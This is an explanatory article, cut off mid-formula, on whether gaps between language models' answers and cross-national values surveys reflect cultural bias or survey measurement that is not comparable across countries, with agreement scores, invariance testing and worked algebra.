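# Telling cultural bias in language models apart from survey measurement that is not comparable across countries

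## How language models are compared with surveys, and why the gaps are ambiguous

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions. People ask these models some questions that have no factual answer, such as whether divorce is justifiable, how much respect authority deserves, or whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy. Social scientists have asked people in many countries such questions since the early 1980s. In the 2020s, researchers began asking language models the same survey questions and comparing their answers with people's. They usually find that the models' answers are closer to those of Americans, Canadians or Swedes than to those of Egyptians or Jordanians.

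An *agreement score* is any number that measures how close a model's answers are to those of a group of survey respondents. A *regional gap* is a difference in agreement scores between countries or regions. Many researchers take a regional gap as a sign of cultural bias in the model, and they may well be right. But that inference is valid only if the survey answers are comparable across countries, so that a 7 on a ten-point scale reflects the same attitude in Cairo as in Stockholm. Experiments on a model alone cannot establish this.

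### The surveys

The World Values Survey supplies most of the human data. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and its teams run a new round about every five years. They question adults in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The target is an effective sample of 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 where the population is below two million and 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as India and Brazil. Each team must translate an English master questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population.

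Nearly all studies of models rely on the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, nominally 2017 to 2022. In the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a merged file from the German data archive GESIS, that wave covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, and the European Values Study adds 59,438 people in 36 countries in and around Europe. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes towards AI, used a provisional release of the eighth wave from April 2026, with 24 samples and 40,960 respondents.

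Most of these people answered an interviewer in person, but the exceptions were not spread evenly across regions. In the seventh wave, Canadians answered on the web, Americans on the web or by telephone, and Australians, New Zealanders and Japanese by post, while teams in every country of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East interviewed face to face. People may answer a question about abortion differently on a web form than to a stranger in their living room, so Canadian and Nigerian answers may not be comparable. Fieldwork also took place years apart, in April and May 2017 in the United States and in June 2023 in India.

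Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys. It has conducted more than 800,000 interviews in over 110 countries, usually with at least 1,000 adults in each, according to its *International Surveys*. Here too, the mode of interview depends on geography. Pew has generally interviewed people by telephone in North America, Western Europe, Japan and South Korea, and door to door elsewhere (Pew Research Center, *Survey Mode and Sample Design*). Wording can also vary from country to country. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which interviewers spoke to 42,151 people in 36 countries. In 24 of them, people placed themselves on a scale from "extreme left" to "extreme right". In Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand, the scale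 ran from "extremely progressive" to "extremely conservative". Pew did not ask the question in the other eight.

The European Social Survey draws new samples every two years and has traditionally interviewed respondents face to face. It began with 22 countries in 2002/03, and 39 have taken part at least once. Its eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, surveyed 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel.

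The Values Survey Module, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Its scores describe countries rather than individuals, on six dimensions that include individualism and power distance. Hofstede derived the first few dimensions from a staff survey that IBM ran in dozens of countries, so the respondents all worked for one company and were not representative of their national populations.

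### Three agreement scores

One family of scores compares whole distributions of answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, record the probability that a model gives to each answer option and set it against the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. For model *m*, country *c* and *n* questions the score is

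$$S_{mc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left[1-\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\big)\right]$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it, average the two distributions, take the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average, and take the square root of the mean of the two divergences. With logarithms to base 2 the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose a model gives 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no". A country that splits 80 to 20 gets a score of 0.88, and a country that splits 50 to 50 gets 0.62. The regional gap between them is 0.26.

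This distance ignores the order of the options. If a model always answers "agree strongly", a country where everyone answers "agree" scores zero, and so does a country where everyone answers "disagree strongly". Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. On a four-option question, the same two countries would score 0.67 and 0.

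Another score is a distance on the *cultural map*, a chart by Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel that places countries on two value dimensions. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the map from 393,536 responses that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study gathered between 2005 and 2022. The map uses ten measures: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy. The *choice items* are the questions on homosexuality and abortion, plus one on divorce that the map leaves out.

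The construction goes as follows. Standardise the answers, then run a principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated answers with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. Rotate the result so that each measure counts mainly towards one sum. Multiply the first sum by 1.81 and add 0.38 to get the horizontal axis, from survival to self-expression values. Multiply the second by 1.61 and subtract 0.01 to get the vertical axis, from traditional to secular values. A country's point is the mean of its respondents' positions, first within each survey year and then across years. A model gets its point from the same ten questions, with the human means, standard deviations and weights applied to its answers. The score is the ordinary distance between the two points:

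$$d_{mc}=\sqrt{(x_m-x_c)^2+(y_m-y_c)^2}$$

A model at (2.0, 0.5) and a country at (0.5, −1.5) are 2.5 units apart. A small distance means close agreement, unlike the score built on distributions, where a high value does.

The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in the ten measures, so two populations can share a point on the map and still disagree about a good deal. Tao and colleagues also had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan from the map because at least one of the ten measures had no valid answers there. All five are Muslim-majority countries, the group with the largest reported distances.

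The simplest score takes one person and one question at a time. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, define it as

$$\text{agreement}=1-\frac{|u-v|}{R}$$

with *u* for the person's answer, *v* for the model's answer to the same question and *R* for the number of answer options. If a person picks 2 on a six-option question and the model picks 5, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Averages over questions and then over people give a country's score. The formula treats all steps on a scale as equally large. It also never quite reaches zero, because the largest possible difference on six options is five, and the floor is higher for questions with fewer options.

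All three formulas use the human answers as respondents gave them, with no term for how an answer's meaning may differ between countries.

### The findings that started the debate

Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They tested a single Anthropic chat model, trained mostly on English text. When they asked the questions as written, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Part of the difference between the model and the respondents arose because the model concentrated its probability on one answer. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among respondents, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of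 Russians chose the economy.

In two further experiments, the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, or the model was asked how someone from a named country would respond. Translation did not bring the model's answers closest to those of people who speak the language. Naming a country did shift the answers towards that country's, though sometimes too far. When asked about sex between unmarried adults with no country named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave 73.9%, but only about 31% of actual Russians chose that answer.

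Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), with 107 countries. They told each model to answer as an average human being, using ten wordings of that instruction for every model except GPT-3, which got one. All five models fell on the self-expression side of the map. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). The models varied more on the secular axis, with no trend over time.

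They then tested *country-prompted models*, which were told to answer as a person from a named country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the answers closer for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The instruction may have replaced default answers that happened to suit Finland with a cruder picture of Finns.

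### The tilt in newer models

Later models still lean Western on the map's horizontal axis, but they do not share a position on the map as a whole. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map exercise between May and July 2026 with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen2.5 family. Two models refused too many questions to receive a position. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, but their vertical positions ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, a spread wider than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

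There is a similar slope within Europe. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4, 47 questions from the European Social Survey in English, twenty times each. Agreement was highest with Swedes and lowest with Bulgarians. The difference averaged about 0.09 across models, or roughly half a step on a question with six options. This gap is modest, but larger than the spread the study found across any single social characteristic, such as education, income or religion.

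Other results fit this pattern less well. Liu and colleagues found that the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, agreed most with those from the United States (0.897) and least with those from Egypt (0.786). Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia also ranked near the top, and China was among the lowest six of the 66 countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on personal dilemmas with World Values Survey data from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey responses, most of all for Nigeria, but for Japan it was more collectivist.

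The choice of score can also change which country the models appear to match best. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave Hofstede's questions to ten country-prompted models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5, for 20 countries. The answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scales, so India did best by plain distance only because its own scores lie near the average. When the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error, the United States ranked first with 1.99, followed by Germany with 1.13. Portugal came second to last at 0.62, below Egypt (0.80) and Iran (0.83), which is hard to reconcile with a simple division into West and non-West.

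The wording of the request can also change the measured gap. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. GPT-5.4's average distance from the matching respondents was 0.34 for the plain English question, 0.31 when it answered as a person from the country, and 0.27 when it predicted what such a person would answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching from answering as the person to predicting their answer barely reduced the distance.

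### How evaluation papers treat comparability

All of these comparisons depend on the survey working the same way in every country, and few of the papers spend much time on whether it does. Some take it for granted. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen, states that the World Values Survey uses random sampling and careful translation "to ensure cross-cultural validity". Liu and colleagues argue that the survey's standardised questionnaire "allows for consistent comparisons". Random sampling makes respondents representative of their country, and a standard questionnaire gives everyone the same question, but neither shows that people in different countries who share an attitude pick the same answer. Pew Research Center, itself a pollster, is more cautious and warns that comparability across languages and cultures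 poses "special challenges".

Other papers mention the doubt only briefly. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) notes in half a sentence that some scholars see problems with comparability, then uses the survey as ground truth for Gemma and OpenAI models in four languages. Durmus and colleagues say in a footnote that the caveats of the survey research they rely on also apply to their work. Wightman and colleagues spend a paragraph on the problem and cite evidence that the value questions in the European Social Survey are more comparable across countries than the World Values Survey's value scales.

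*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the value orientations of models, is unusual in openly discussing *measurement invariance*, the property that questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. It acknowledges that the human index it borrows lacks this property, and notes that Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Survey researchers disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs, but most readers of the model studies would never learn of this dispute.

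The dispute has practical consequences, as two survey comparisons that involved no language model show. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), a reanalysis of survey data from 68 countries and regions, found that some places changed rank when the analysts allowed for unequal measurement. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers 155 countries, found that different survey programmes disagree about the same country.

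### What lies behind an answer

Survey researchers distinguish between items and constructs. An *item* is one question with its answer options, such as whether divorce is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A *construct*, or latent variable, is the unobserved attitude that a set of items is meant to measure, such as tolerance of other people's private choices. Analysts infer the construct from the answers, usually by assuming that the expected answer rises linearly with the construct.

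The slope of such a line is the item's *loading*, or how much answers change when the construct changes by one unit. One more unit of tolerance might raise the answer by two points in a country where people see divorce as a matter of personal freedom, but by half a point where divorce is mostly a matter of property and family alliances. The line's *intercept* is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the construct. If translators render "justifiable" with a word closer to "praiseworthy", people will give lower answers at every level of tolerance, and the intercept will drop.

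Suppose a model answers 8 on the divorce question, while a typical respondent answers 7 in country A and 5 in country B. By the score of Wightman and colleagues, the model's agreement is 0.9 with A and 0.7 with B. If the intercepts and loadings are equal in the two countries, people in B really are less tolerant, and the model is closer to A. But if people in both countries are equally tolerant and the translation in B lowers every answer by two points, the data would be identical and the gap of 0.2 would come entirely from the questionnaire.

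A regional gap therefore has several possible causes. The model may lean towards the values of some populations. The scale may not fit every country, because its items group differently or have different factor loadings. Translation can shift responses to individual items, and the seventh wave of the World Values Survey alone exists in more than 50 language versions.

People also differ in *response style*, a habit of using the answer scale the same way whatever the question, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing the endpoints. A model that often picks the midpoint will appear to agree with populations that avoid extremes. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and concluded it does not explain their main findings, though it may matter for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to answer in the middle.

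The gaps may also reflect the make-up of the samples rather than nationality, if one country's respondents are older, more educated or more urban than another's. This was a minor factor in the European data. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted every country to the same social profile, the spread of country averages for GPT-5.5 fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The effect could be larger outside Europe. GESIS lists Hindi as the only interview language in India, Urdu in Pakistan and Swahili in Kenya, which leaves out anyone who cannot follow an interview in those languages. Noise in the human samples and in the model could also contribute to the gaps. Nguyen and Ahmad moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units just by changing the tone of the prompt.

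These sources can affect the gap in opposite directions. Suppose people in country B really are less tolerant than people in country A, but a lenient translation raises their typical answer from 5 to 7. Then A and B both score 0.9, the regional gap is zero, and a model biased towards A passes the audit.

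## Which part of a gap comes from the model and which from the survey

A translation can create a regional gap if it is harsh, or hide one if it is lenient. Algebra shows how the size of the error depends on each country's intercepts and loadings. It also shows that in many of these comparisons, the size of the difference between two countries comes entirely from the human data.

### Splitting the gap

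Müller and Schäfer (2017), in *Latent Mean (Comparison)*, start from one person's answer. It equals the item's intercept, plus the loading times the person's position on the construct, plus a random error. The errors average out over a country, so the mean answer of country *g* to item *j* is

$$\bar{x}_{jg}=\tau_{jg}+\lambda_{jg}\,\kappa_g$$

where τ is the intercept, λ the loading and κ the construct mean, the average position of the country's people on the construct.

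Müller and Schäfer's example uses three questions about political trust from the 2012 European Social Survey, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. They fix Norway's construct mean at 0 and estimate Italy's at −2.917. For trust in politicians, the intercept is 5.125 and the loading 1.099 in both countries, so the expected mean answers are 5.1 in Norway and 1.9 in Italy. They can attribute that whole difference to trust only because they forced the intercepts and loadings to be equal. The statistical model's fit was only just acceptable, which they take as a hint that the questions may not work identically in the two countries.

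Now let *m* be a language model's answer to the same item. Its *signed gap* from country *g* is the model's answer minus the country's mean answer. Pick a reference intercept and loading, marked with a 0 below. A natural choice is those of the language version that the model answered, usually English. The signed gap then splits into two parts:

$$m_j-\bar{x}_{jg}=\underbrace{m_j-(\tau_{j0}+\lambda_{j0}\kappa_g)}_{\text{comparable part}}+\underbrace{(\tau_{j0}-\tau_{jg})+(\lambda_{j0}-\lambda_{jg})\kappa_g}_{\text{survey part}}$$

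The comparable part is the gap that would remain if the item worked in country *g* as it does in the reference version. The survey part comes from differences between how the item works in that country and in the reference version. Changing the reference intercept would shift every country's comparable part by the same amount, so differences between countries would stay the same.

Take the divorce question again, with invented numbers. The model answers 8, the reference intercept is 5, and the loading is 1 everywhere.

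| Country | Intercept | Construct mean | Mean answer | Signed gap | Comparable part | Survey part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

People in countries A and B are equally tolerant, but the questionnaire in B lowers every answer by a point. The model therefore looks twice as far from B as from A, and a careless reader would report a bias towards A. People in country C are a point less tolerant than those in A, but their questionnaire raises every answer by a point, so the survey shows no difference between A and C.

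The problem in C does not show up in the averages. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) review methods for finding items that people at the same level of the construct answer differently because of their group. They warn that equal group averages do not show that the items are free of such differences.

The survey part of the gap multiplies unequal loadings by the construct mean, so they have no effect on a country whose construct mean is zero and a larger effect the further the mean is from zero. If a country's loading were 0.5 instead of 1, its mean answer would be a full point too low at a construct mean of 2, but only a tenth of a point too low at 0.2. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* simulated scales in which one or two items had unequal intercepts or loadings. Unequal intercepts substantially distorted the difference between group averages,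 while unequal loadings had only small effects. Chen (2008), in *What Happens If We Compare Chopsticks With Forks?*, found that either problem can produce a difference between groups where none exists.

In real survey data, intercepts also seem to vary across countries more often than loadings do. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* examined three questions from the sixth wave of the World Values Survey about what is essential to democracy, across 60 countries. Depending on the question, the intercept was non-invariant in 37% to 55% of countries. The loading was non-invariant in at most 22%.

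### Why the model's answer cancels out

A model that is not told a country gives one answer to each question, and researchers compare that one answer with every country. Subtract the signed gap for country *h* from the signed gap for country *g*:

$$(m_j-\bar{x}_{jg})-(m_j-\bar{x}_{jh})=\bar{x}_{jh}-\bar{x}_{jg}$$

Subtracting one signed gap from the other cancels the model's answer and leaves the difference between the two human averages. That difference would be the same for any model, including a program that answers 3 to everything. In the example, the model that answers 8 has signed gaps of 1 from A and 2 from B, while the program that answers 3 has gaps of −4 and −3. The gap from B is one point higher in both cases, and that point comes from the questionnaire.

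Errors in the human data therefore carry over in full to the difference between two countries' gaps. If a translation lowers every answer in country B by one point, the difference between B's signed gap and any other country's changes by exactly one point. A better model does not reduce this error. Neither does asking more questions, because the cancellation happens item by item and the error affects every item.

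The setting is common. For example, Wightman and colleagues compared each model's most frequent answer with respondents' answers in every country they studied. The cancellation fails only when the model's answer changes with the country, either because the researchers translated the question or because they named a country in the prompt.

### What happens when the score drops the sign

Most agreement scores use distances, which treat an answer two points too high the same as one two points too low, so the model's position on the scale matters again. Countries A and B in the table have mean answers of 7 and 6, although their people are equally tolerant.

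A permissive model that answers 8 is closer to country A's score of 7 than to country B's 6, so it looks biased towards A. A strict model that answers 3 is closer to B's score, so it looks biased towards B. A model that answers 6.5 is equally far from both and looks neutral. With a comparable questionnaire, all three models would be equally far from both countries, so the apparent biases come from the translation fault.

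A shift of one point in a country's mean answer changes its distance from the model's answer by at most one point. The distance can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which side of the model's answer the country's mean starts and ends. A fault in the human data can also change how models rank, because it can move a country's mean closer to one model and further from another. The fault changes every model's distance by the same amount, which preserves their ranking, only if the models are all on the same side of the country's answers.

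Some scores, like the one Wightman and colleagues use, measure the model's distance to each person before averaging, so they also depend on how spread out a country's answers are. If the model answers 6 on a ten-point item, a country where everyone answers 6 gets an agreement of 1, while a country where half the people answer 2 and half answer 10 gets 0.6, even though both have the same mean answer. A higher loading spreads answers out, so an unequal loading that barely moves a country's average can still lower its score.

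The measured gap also depends on whether the distance is taken before or after combining items. Suppose a country's true mean answer is 6 on two items, the same as the model's, but translation raises the country's survey mean by a point on one item and lowers it by a point on the other. Combining the items first, as the cultural map does, gives no gap if the items carry equal weight, while taking the distance on each item and then averaging gives a gap of one point.

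Another way to drop information is to compare patterns of answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with 2,357 American and 2,808 Chinese respondents on 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey. Its score is the cosine similarity, which treats each set of answers as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows. The study acknowledges that a tendency to rate everything higher or lower can cause spurious differences in this score. For example, a model that answers 2 and 8 on two questions has a similarity of 1 with a country that averages 1 and 4, because the proportions are the same. If both of the country's averages were three points higher, the similarity would drop to 0.96.

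### Matching answers and sharing values

How much this matters depends on what a study claims. It may claim that a model reproduces the answers people in a country give, or that the model's values are closer to one country's than to another's. Papers often move from the first claim to the second, but the two need different evidence.

Researchers do not need scales that are comparable across countries to show that a model reproduces survey answers, because the target is the answers as given. If the Turkish wording of a question lowers everyone's answer by a point, a model that predicts Turkish answers well should predict the lower number. Correcting the survey data for this effect would make the model's prediction look inaccurate.

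The study by Wedgwood and colleagues is a good example. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the country-specific answers with those of people interviewed in the same language in the same country, such as Hindi speakers in India. They then measured how much an instruction naming the country helped:

$$\text{gain}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

Here *B* is the model's answer to the plain English question, *R* is its answer when the prompt names the country, *H* is the distribution of human answers, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. The same human answers appear in both terms. A positive gain means that naming Jordan moved the model towards the answers Jordanians gave the interviewers, whatever effect the Arabic questionnaire had on those answers.

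Every model except Claude gained most when asked to predict how someone from the country would answer. The average gain from prediction was 0.075 for Gemini, 0.073 for GPT-5.4, 0.034 for Qwen and 0.019 for Claude. Gemini's lead is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of these questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

The gains also differed by country. Jordan had the largest gain for every model except Claude. For GPT-5.4, the gain was only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's answers moved away from those of British, Canadian and American respondents. The models' plain answers were further from Jordanian answers to begin with, which left more room for improvement, so the larger gain does not mean that the models represent Jordanians better than Britons. Wedgwood and colleagues also note that the British, Canadian and American cases needed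 smaller and more selective adjustments. We cannot tell from the gain how much of Jordan's initial distance reflected values and how much reflected the questionnaire.

A model prompted to answer for a particular country may reproduce the survey's faults. Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models have memorised the World Values Survey's questions and published results. A model that had memorised Jordan's averages would match them, including any distortion from translation errors. The match would show only that the model can reproduce the survey's answers, so it would not be evidence about values.

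*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) evaluates how evenly models simulate the values of people in different countries. It cites the "shared measurement structure" of survey data as one reason for using the World Values Survey. The study needs such a structure if it aims to compare values, but not if it aims only to reproduce answers.

A claim that a model's values are nearer to one country's than to another's depends on the part of the gap that is comparable across countries. It also assumes that the model's answer measures the same construct as a person's answer, which has to be checked separately. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was nearest to Finland and furthest from Jordan, which is safe as a statement about ten survey measures. We can say that GPT-4o's values are closer to those of Finns than to those of Jordanians only if we know that the measures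 work alike in both countries.

### What the survey answers cannot settle

The two parts cannot be estimated from the survey data alone, because nobody observes the construct mean. Müller and Schäfer point out that three items in one country give three averages, but the equation has four unknowns: three intercepts and one construct mean. More items do not help, because each adds one average and one unknown intercept.

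Comparing several countries helps only if the analyst assumes that some intercepts are equal. Without such an assumption, one can add any number *c* to a country's construct mean and make up for it in the intercepts:

$$(\tau_{jg}-\lambda_{jg}c)+\lambda_{jg}(\kappa_g+c)=\tau_{jg}+\lambda_{jg}\kappa_g$$

The expected answers are identical for every value of *c*. In the table, B's mean answer of 6 could come from an intercept of 4 and a construct mean of 2, which would mean the questionnaire lowers the answers. It could also come from an intercept of 5 and a construct mean of 1, which would mean people in B are less tolerant. If every other item in B is also a point lower, we cannot tell from the survey answers alone which explanation is right, however many people respond.

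In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) study this problem for yes-or-no items in two groups with equal loadings. With at least three items and large samples, the data determine everything except a shift of this kind, which is one number per country. That number is needed to say whose values a model is nearer to.

To separate a group's attitude from differences in how the items work, analysts usually rely on an *anchor item*, which they know or assume works the same way in all groups. Wallin and Huang show the effect of a bad anchor with an example in which five items have equal loadings and one group's intercepts depart from the reference by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the first three items are sound and the last two are not. If an analyst picks the fifth item as the anchor, its departure becomes 0 by assumption, the others become −0.8,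 −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the group's construct mean rises by 0.8. The three sound items now look faulty, and the group appears to have more of the attitude than it does. Both descriptions fit the data equally well. The analyst can tell from the data that the departures of the fourth and fifth items differ by 0.2, but not which of the two items is at fault.

If no anchor is known, one can assume that most items are unbiased and choose the shift that minimizes the total size of the departures. Chen and colleagues prove that, with equal loadings, this gives the right answer whenever more than half of the items are free of bias. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Accounting for Measurement Bias* to rank 37 countries in PISA 2022, an international test of 15-year-olds, using data from 277,138 students on 169 items. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for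 PISA because test developers carefully review the items for cultural fairness.

Values surveys have only three choice items, so at least two would have to be sound, and the whole comparison would then depend on those two. All three also ask whether something is justifiable. If a translator picks a harsh word for "justifiable", all three items shift together, and the method will classify the items as sound and the country as less tolerant. A habit of choosing high numbers would also shift all three together.

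Researchers need another kind of information to tell which part of a gap comes from the model and which from the survey. It could come from an anchor item they have independent reasons to trust, items worded in the opposite direction, or vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates. Evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as how people behave, can also help.

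### When survey errors make a model look Western

Even large survey errors don't necessarily create an apparent Western tilt in a model. When a model answers tolerance questions more permissively than people in any country, survey errors exaggerate its Western tilt only if they make non-Western countries look less permissive relative to Western ones. If the errors make non-Western countries look relatively more permissive, the measured tilt is too small.

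Survey errors with no regional pattern can also shrink the gap between Western and non-Western countries in their distance from the model. Suppose a Western country is really 0.2 points from the model and a non-Western country 3 points, and that translation moves each country's mean answer up or down by one point with equal chance. The Western country's distance becomes 1.2 or 0.8, an average of 1. The non-Western country's becomes 4 or 2, an average of 3. The expected gap therefore falls from 2.8 points to 2. Because random errors would tend to hide a Western tilt of this kind, anyone who blames the tilt on the survey needs to show that its errors push answers in a particular direction.

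Some evidence suggests that simple averages can remain usable despite a good deal of non-comparability. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt analysed trust questions from the European Social Survey, answered by 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for small differences between countries in how the items work (approximate invariance). In the study of democracy attitudes, simple and adjusted averages were also strongly correlated despite many unequal intercepts, although some countries changed rank noticeably.

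These results are reassuring about errors that affect single items and partly cancel out, but less so about errors that all items share. If people in one region tend to give high ratings on every trust question, both the simple and the adjusted averages will be too high, and the two will still agree.

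## Testing whether a scale measures the same thing in every country

The divorce example used invented intercepts and loadings. Researchers estimate real ones by fitting a statistical model to the survey answers. They then check how much worse the model fits when these numbers are forced to be equal in every country. The standard method is *multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*, which the statistician Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. It can show that some items on a scale work differently from the others, but it cannot detect a shift that all of them share, so a scale can pass every step below and still give misleading comparisons between countries.

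### Choosing the items and fitting each country

The analyst first decides which items measure which construct. For example, an invented survey might measure tolerance of other people's private choices with four questions on whether divorce, abortion, homosexuality and sex before marriage are justifiable. The statistical model treats tolerance as a *reflective* construct, one that causes the answers. More tolerant people should then rate all four as more justifiable, so the answers should be correlated. Other indices are *formative*, meaning that researchers define them as a combination of their items. Those items need not be correlated, so this test does not suit them.

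Within a country, the model predicts how any two items *j* and *k* vary together:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_j,x_k)=\lambda_j\lambda_k\psi$$

Here λ is an item's loading and ψ is the variance of the construct, which the analyst can set to 1. With four items, the model has eight unknowns (a loading and an error variance for each item) and the data provide ten variances and covariances, so the analyst can test whether the model fits. With three items, there are six unknowns and six variances and covariances, so the model fits perfectly whatever people answered. With a single item, there are two unknowns and only one variance, which is not enough to estimate them.

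The number of items matters for studies of language models, because many of these studies compare single questions. No factor model can show that the happiness question on the cultural map works the same way in Jordan and Finland. That would require more questions about the same construct, or evidence from outside the questionnaire. With the three choice items of the World Values Survey, an analyst cannot check within a country whether a single construct lies behind them, but can still check whether their loadings and intercepts match across countries.

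The next step is to fit the model in each country separately. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, suggest that standardised loadings should exceed about 0.3 to 0.4. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* tested three questions about a liberal notion of democracy, such as free elections, and three about an authoritarian one, such as the army taking over when the government is incompetent. The liberal items had sizeable positive loadings in every country except Haiti. The authoritarian items clearly failed at this step. Their loadings varied in size and even in sign, so the same answer could indicate more of the attitude in one country and less in another. Only the liberal items went on to the next steps.

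### Equal structure, equal loadings, equal intercepts

The analyst now fits all countries together, three times, with more forced equality each time.

| Level | Equal in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which construct | The structure of the scale, but no scores |
| Metric invariance | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
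| Scalar invariance | Also the intercepts | Construct means |

We can picture an item as one line per country, with the construct on the horizontal axis and the expected answer on the vertical axis, as in the teaching text *Measurement Invariance*. Under configural invariance alone, the lines can have different slopes and heights. Metric invariance makes them parallel, and scalar invariance makes them coincide.

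If the lines are parallel, one more unit of tolerance raises the answer by the same amount in every country. Researchers can then test whether ten more years of age lower tolerance as much in Sweden as in Egypt. They cannot yet say which country is more tolerant, because the lines may be at different heights. Determining whether a model's values are closer to Swedish than to Egyptian values also requires comparing levels, so it requires scalar invariance.

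A further level, *strict invariance*, also requires the error variances to be equal. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most studies skip it because comparing means does not require it. It does matter for agreement scores that compare a model with each respondent, because these scores depend on how spread out the answers are, and random error adds to the spread.

*Measurement invariance of a general cognitive performance measure across 27 European countries*, which also covers Israel, follows the whole sequence. It fits the model to data pooled from all participants, then to each country separately, and then to all countries together at each of the three levels.

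### Measuring the loss of fit

Each new equality constraint makes the fit somewhat worse or leaves it unchanged. The oldest measure of misfit is chi-square, which grows with the gap between the means and covariances in the data and those the model implies. In a survey of tens of thousands of people, a chi-square test will reject equality over differences too small to matter. It can also reject equality that holds. *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance* (Sokolov, 2019) reports that this happened in simulations by Leslie Rutkowski and Dubravka Svetina with 10 to 20 groups.

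Researchers therefore rely more on two indices that start from the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom, the number of ways in which the data could contradict the model:

$$\mathrm{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{G\,(\chi^2-df)}{N\cdot df}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2-df}{\chi^2_0-df_0}$$

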